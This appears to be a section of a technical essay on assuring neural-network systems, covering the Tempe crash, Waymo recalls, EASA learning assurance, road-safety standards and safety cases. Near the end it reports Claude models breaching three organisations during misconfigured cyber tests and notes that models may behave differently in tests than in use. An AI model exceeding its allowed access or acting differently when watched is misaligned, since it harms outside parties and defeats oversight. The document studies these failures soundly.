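The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second. ATG designed this pause because it worried about false alarms. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the software did not warn her. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent a crash, the software would only sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually.

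According to the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Steady braking at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 18 miles per hour. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With both limits applied, the SUV would still have hit at about 35 miles per hour, so removing the pause alone would have made little difference.

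An earlier prediction would have made much more difference. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 50 metres away. By the same calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit.

ATG could have measured the network's false-alarm rate on representative recordings to find out whether it needed the pause at all. But that rate would not have shown what the pause would do to someone in the road. That requires a closed-loop simulation or a calculation like the one above.

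The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which ATG switched off during automated driving. The radars of the two systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but an independent track test also found that the car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly. A test of ATG's network would not have shown that the car had lost this protection.

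#### The safety driver and the company

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact, and named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

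The NTSB attributed several contributing factors to the company's weak safety culture. ATG had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it reduced the number of people in each vehicle from two to one, which let it run more vehicles. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

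No method that examines a network would have exposed these problems. A carmaker could find them by auditing how its drivers work and asking what happens if the person who is supposed to take over when the system fails stops paying attention.

ATG later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. By then the company had also changed the software's path prediction and made it keep an object's history when the object's class changed, so the simulation can't separate the effect of a better classifier from that of better rules around it.

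### Robotaxi recalls

More recent failures have followed a similar pattern. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo explained the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

Waymo's cars had long followed a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule caused no known problems until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

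The filing doesn't specify whether the prediction method was a neural network, but a tester would face the same difficulty either way. Someone who compared the old and new predictions with what other vehicles actually did might have found the new ones better. The fault appeared only when the system used the new predictions with the old rule at a stopped school bus. To find it, Waymo would have had to rerun whole-system scenarios with school buses after changing the predictor.

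The update may not have solved the problem. The Austin incident in January 2026 happened after it, though in that case the car drove on just after the remote assistant answered. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator has opened a further inquiry because most of the incidents came after the remedy. Different faults can produce the same dangerous behaviour, so a fix based on a plausible explanation of the early cases may not prevent later ones.

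A second recall concerned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced some countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The filing attributes the behaviour to giving priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

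Waymo's cars may have failed to recognise construction zones, ranked another hazard higher, or both. The distinction matters for V&V because more tests or training pictures of construction zones could help with a recognition failure, but even a perfect detector would not have corrected the ranking. Waymo's remedy covered both possibilities and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

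The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November 2026, after California had barred its cars from the state's freeways. A recall announced at the same time concerned police officers directing traffic. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives a second-hand account of the collision that led to it. A Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer's signal, but after passing traffic hid the officer, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle.

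Waymo reportedly found that its software didn't reliably retain the signal while the officer was out of sight. As in Tempe, the software lost information it had already gathered. A monitor for unfamiliar images would probably not have raised an alert, since a view of passing cars is ordinary.

### Language models in misconfigured tests

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, also depend on the system around them. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the company said a "configuration error" had given the models access to the open internet.

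The configuration was only part of the cause, because the models also had to act on the access they had. But the same models could not have reached those organisations from a properly isolated environment. Examining the weights would not have revealed that the test environment was open, so an assessor has to check an agent's connections and permissions as well as the model.

### Few cases, unevenly reported

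One death, a few recalls and three breaches can show how a system failed, but not how often such failures happen. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* states that two companies' disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Even for road deaths, which are simpler to count, a useful estimate requires enormous mileage.

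Which incidents become known also depends on who is watching. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* reports that Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week and that the agency considered earlier incidents highly likely. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing vehicles. A city whose buses lack such cameras would probably report fewer violations even if the cars behaved no better there.

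Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones. Without that search, the public record might contain no Anthropic cases. Other companies may have no recorded cases because nobody has searched for them.

Investigations also lack a comparison group. Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the school bus in Austin that morning. To compare the Waymo car with human drivers, the NTSB would need to know how often each kind of driver meets a stopped school bus and how often each passes it. Similarly, the death in Tempe is not enough to judge how dangerous the changing labels were. That would require knowing how often labels changed on the thousands of trips that ended safely.

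Investigators seldom examine a network's weights. The NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash used data and a playback supplied by ATG, and it describes classes, paths and rules rather than layers or neurons. In both NHTSA recall filings, the field for describing the cause is blank. Investigators can read a braking rule or watch a video of a distracted driver, but to find out why a classifier changed its output they would need the exact weights and the original sensor data. These reports may therefore emphasise rules, people and company practice partly because those were what investigators could examine.

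## Safety arguments and standards that combine the evidence

Before a car with a pedestrian detector goes on sale, someone has to decide whether the combined evidence is good enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of oil platforms in British waters have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, a requirement introduced after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

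A safety argument starts from a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test, calculation or record to support. It must also give reasons to believe that the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

### A fragment for the pedestrian detector

In an example with invented figures, a carmaker claims that its car will stop in time for a pedestrian in its lane in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters. The claim covers driving on city streets at up to 15 metres a second, by day or at dusk, when the camera can see the pedestrian from 40 metres away. The engineers support the claim by dividing the 40 metres among the parts of the system.

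| Smaller claim | Distance used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector and tracker confirm the pedestrian within 20 pictures | 10 m | 3,000 recorded approaches without a failure |
| The planner reacts and the brakes reach full force within 0.3 seconds | 4.5 m | Code review, software tests and timing measurements |
| The car then slows by at least 6 metres per second every second | 18.75 m | Track tests on dry and wet roads |

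The distances add up to 33.25 metres, which leaves 6.75 metres to spare. A reviewer might accept the arithmetic but object to the first row. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 approaches without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That uses up the whole failure allowance in the top claim, so the planner and brakes could never fail. To leave half the allowance for them, the engineers would need about 6,000 approaches without a failure.

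The first row also depends on the recorded approaches resembling the ones the car will meet. This claim is missing from the table, and the evidence for it would be the carmaker's collection records.

Other network-level evidence contributes less to this argument. A local robustness proof could support a claim that a stated amount of camera noise won't remove a detection, but only for the pictures it covers. Checks on the training program make it less likely that the recorded approaches missed a fault. A neuron coverage figure doesn't support any of the claims.

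The argument has a larger gap, because the top claim covers only pedestrians whom the camera can see from 40 metres away. A child who steps out from behind a parked van may be 12 metres away when she first appears. Even if the detector finds her in the first picture, the car needs 23.75 metres to stop (0.5 for that picture, 4.5 to react and 18.75 to brake), so no improvement to the network would prevent this collision. To stop within 12 metres, the car would have to be travelling at about 10 metres a second or less when she appeared. The safety case therefore needs another claim, that the planner slows the car beside parked vans, supported by evidence from simulation and track tests.

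### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in setting out what evidence a neural network needs. In conventional aircraft software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for a trained weight. In its first guidance on machine learning, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed moving the effort to the data and the learning process, an approach it called "learning assurance". It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on samples will perform adequately on data it hasn't seen.

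The guidance that EASA later issued for systems that assist people arranges the work in stages, which run roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture | What the network is for, in which conditions it must work, and how it fits with the rest of the system |
| Data | The data are correct, complete and representative of those conditions, and the test data stayed separate from the training data |
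| Learning process | Why the developer chose this network architecture, learning algorithm, hyperparameters and measures of performance |
| Training | What happened in training, and how the model performed on the training and validation data |
| Verification of the trained model | The model performs well enough on test data, is stable under small changes and copes with unusual conditions |
| Implementation | What changed when engineers converted the model to run on the aircraft's computer |
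| Verification of the implemented model | The converted model, running on that computer, still meets its requirements |

The last two stages address a weakness of many proofs, which apply to a network with exact arithmetic rather than the rounded version that runs in the aircraft. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. This process is drawn as a W because the data and learning form one V and the implementation forms a second.

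A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's latest guidance, the agency treats a precise description of this domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a line of code, but they can show that it occurred in conditions the developer had declared and tested.

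This link is much weaker than the one it replaces. A detector can miss a pedestrian in clear daylight, well inside its domain, and the description of the domain won't explain why. The description is still useful to developers deciding which data to collect and to operators deciding when not to use the system, and it provides conditions for a monitor to check. The essay reports that EASA doesn't expect anyone to verify every behaviour of a learning system, and that it aims instead to keep the remaining uncertainty within limits.

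EASA also assigns each system an assurance level based on how much harm its failure could cause, and a higher level requires more evidence and closer scrutiny. The latest guidance proposes an exception for systems with a "net safety benefit". If a developer shows that a system makes operations safer overall, the required level could drop by one step, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. This exception has some merit, because a strict requirement can keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit. But the developer would have to estimate how many accidents the system prevents, and such estimates need far more data than most new systems have.

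In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask in six areas: intended function, safety impact, AI assurance, the human role, monitoring in operation, and the authority's own expertise and access to evidence. Only AI assurance is mainly about the data and the model. Under the human role, for example, an authority would ask whether the pilot can realistically do what the developer expects when something goes wrong. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, as the crash in Tempe showed.

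### Proofs about a maintenance network

EASA and Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, investigated how far proofs could supply the evidence for learning assurance. They reported on the project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), in 2023. Their example was a network that uses a series of measurements of a mechanical bearing's condition to estimate its remaining useful life, which is how much longer it can run before it needs replacing.

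The project checked two main kinds of property, stability and monotonicity. Stability means that small changes in the measurements change the estimate by no more than a stated amount. It is local robustness for a network that outputs a number instead of a class, and checking it helps meet EASA's objective that the developer verify the trained model's stability. Monotonicity means that signs of greater wear never lengthen the estimated life. It comes from engineers' knowledge of how bearings fail, so proving it helps to show that the model meets its functional requirements.

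Neither property shows that the estimate is right. A network that always output "100 hours" would be perfectly stable, and its estimate would never rise as the bearing wore out. Collins also contributed networks of this type to the annual verification competition, with a third kind of property that would expose this fault. It requires the estimate to lie in a stated range whenever the measurements lie in certain ranges. Someone still has to use data from real bearings to decide which ranges are correct.

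The example suits proof better than a pedestrian detector does, because each measurement has a physical meaning and engineers know whether the estimate should rise or fall when a measurement changes. It is also less urgent if maintenance staff use the estimate only to decide which bearing to inspect first, since a wrong answer may then cost money without endangering anyone. The network becomes much more important to safety if the airline cancels inspections because of the estimate, even though the network's weights are the same.

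An assessor who accepts a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but does need approval if people rely on the output unchecked. The same reasoning would favour verifiers that produce checkable proofs.

### Rules that are still in draft

None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as technical guidance on how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

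AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, but comments eventually closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had still not responded to the comments on its proposal.

The proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules that may need to change, from those on aircraft design to those on air traffic controllers' licences. The work builds on the second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024.

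On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit statements of knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards (EASA, 2026). Learning assurance for a reinforcement learner can't rely only on checking a fixed set of labelled examples, because the system's own actions affect which situations it learns from. The developer also has to justify the simulator or other environment where it trained.

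The new issue also covers Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. This makes the system-level argument harder. A Level 1 developer can argue that a pilot will notice some of the network's mistakes, provided there is evidence that pilots do. At Level 3 the developer may not be able to argue this, and would then need other safeguards instead.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on how to develop and assure aircraft systems that contain machine learning. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been preparing it since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee had published only two documents by August 2025, a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. It opened a draft of the standard for comment that month, according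 to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In mid-2025, the working group's EUROCAE page listed the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

Applicants can seek approval without waiting for all this, because EASA can set special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product whose technology the ordinary rules don't cover. EASA was already using its first two concept papers this way when it published its AI Roadmap in 2023. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn of a runway overrun, and the next to systems that detect other aircraft. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought a traffic detection system might gain approval early in 2026, and said continuous safety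 assessment would support it once it was in service. These forecasts don't establish that EASA has approved either system.

### Why ISO 26262 fits badly

ISO 26262 dates from 2011 and was written for conventional electronics and software. An engineer first rates each hazard by how often people are exposed to it, how easily the driver can control it and how severe the harm could be. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. Functions below level A need only ordinary quality management.

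This part of the standard works for any technology, since the ratings concern the hazard and not the program. The trouble comes with the practices that each level requires. In six workshops with Swedish vehicle makers and suppliers, Borg and colleagues collected questions that the standard couldn't answer:

- Is a network a single software unit or a larger component?
- What does complete test coverage mean for a network, and how much is sufficient?
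- Which measure of accuracy should a requirement use, and what value is acceptable?
- Could engineers treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure?

The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures because engineers expect some parts to wear out and can measure how often they do. It treats software faults as mistakes to prevent through careful development. A misclassification resembles both. The network gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same picture, as faulty software would, but whether the camera ever takes that picture depends partly on chance. A hardware target would let the carmaker use a measured failure rate, but it would be misleading if the errors came in runs or depended on the weather.

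The workshops gave more attention to another solution, a "safety cage" around the network, which is a runtime monitor with a safe track to fall back on. Borg and colleagues cite a proposal by Heckemann and others to divide the safety requirement between the network and the cage. The carmaker could develop the complex network under ordinary quality management and the simple cage to one of the stricter safety levels. The advantage is that existing practices would apply to the cage. But the division works only if the cage catches the network's dangerous errors, and the tests of image monitors have not yet shown that it would.

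In the survey of 49 practitioners, 18 rated simulated test cases "extremely promising", more than for any other solution. Respondents rated probabilistic methods lowest. The survey didn't ask about ISO 26262 directly, so the criticism of the standard comes from the workshops and the earlier literature. The objections are still specific enough to check against the standard's text, regardless of how many people raised them. Borg and colleagues concluded that the industry probably needed new standards instead of small changes to the old one.

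### What the newer road standards add

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. In the parked-van example, the car hits the child although nothing malfunctions. The detector, planner and brakes all meet their specifications.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the title "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers following it look for weaknesses in the specification or in the system's performance, and for the conditions that make them dangerous. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Engineers group scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

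Spanfelner and others, whom Borg and colleagues cited, had already argued that any model of a car's surroundings simplifies them and will sometimes be insufficient, so designers should accept this and add other measures to reach the safety goal. The standard sets out a procedure for doing so, but engineers can't use it to determine when they have found enough of the unknown scenarios. Driving another million miles without meeting a new one is encouraging only if those miles resemble the roads where customers will drive.

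ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) It covers safety requirements for the AI, the selection and care of data, design, testing, and monitoring after release. It also calls for an assurance argument that connects this evidence to the safety of the vehicle. In the pedestrian example, the carmaker would have to explain how a miss rate measured on pictures supports a claim about whether the car stops in time.

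The specification gives carmakers a common list of topics for their safety arguments, which the workshop participants lacked. It doesn't set a universal pass mark for a network's accuracy or robustness. Such a mark would be hard to defend, because a miss rate that is harmless in one vehicle can be fatal in another.

### Arguments made to fit a decision

Critics object that a safety case can rationalise a decision someone has already made. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that asking people to show a system is safe encourages them to look for favourable evidence and overlook the rest. By the time they write the case, the company may have spent years on the product and announced a launch date.

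The standard example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's recently completed safety case should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for so long. He described their work as a paperwork exercise.

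A carmaker could make the same mistake with much better tools. Its engineers might present a thousand robustness proofs, high neuron coverage and an excellent test score without ever asking about the parked van. So much evidence would make the safety case look stronger, even though all of it concerned the network.

Defenders of safety cases reply that people form unjustified beliefs about safety with or without one, and that writing the argument down at least lets others challenge it. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter, focus them on risk and have people who knew the aircraft write them. Some engineers list possible objections to each claim and record how they answered them. An independent reviewer with access to the data can add further objections.

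Neural networks give defenders of safety arguments a further reason to prefer them to the usual alternative, a list of required practices. Such a list works when experience has shown that the practices produce safe systems. The workshops on ISO 26262 found that several established practices had no clear meaning for a network, so a developer could follow the list as far as possible and still know little about the risk. With an explicit argument, the developer at least has to explain why each piece of evidence matters.

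The criticism remains strong where the same company writes the safety case, judges it and profits from the launch. A reviewer who agrees the claims and pass marks before the tests begin, and who is free to refuse approval, can reduce the problem.

### Frontier language models

The essay on EASA's third issue reports that the agency excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost any task, from what it can currently certify. The agency accepts language models bought from outside suppliers, but only where a failure would do limited harm. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, has no single job or operational design domain on which to base a safety argument. The developer of a model that writes software and answers medical questions can't list its conditions of use as the maker of a runway warning system can.

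*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four kinds of argument that such models are safe. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave safely even if it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The inability argument is the simplest to support with tests, but it fails once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument from good behaviour is much harder to support, because the model may behave differently in tests than in use.

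Some developers have written safety cases into their policies. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applied them to models that reach certain dangerous levels of capability, and allowed general release only after a company governance body had found the safety case adequate. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of what parts of a safety case for more capable models might contain, and the UK's AI Security Institute has worked on templates. These show what an argument could look like, but do not establish that any particular model is safe.

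These arrangements differ from aircraft certification in who decides. EASA can refuse to approve a manufacturer's product, whereas under Google DeepMind's framework the company set the thresholds, wrote the case and judged it.

A safety argument that relies on controls outside the model also needs evidence that those controls work, such as the result of trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests would have failed this check.
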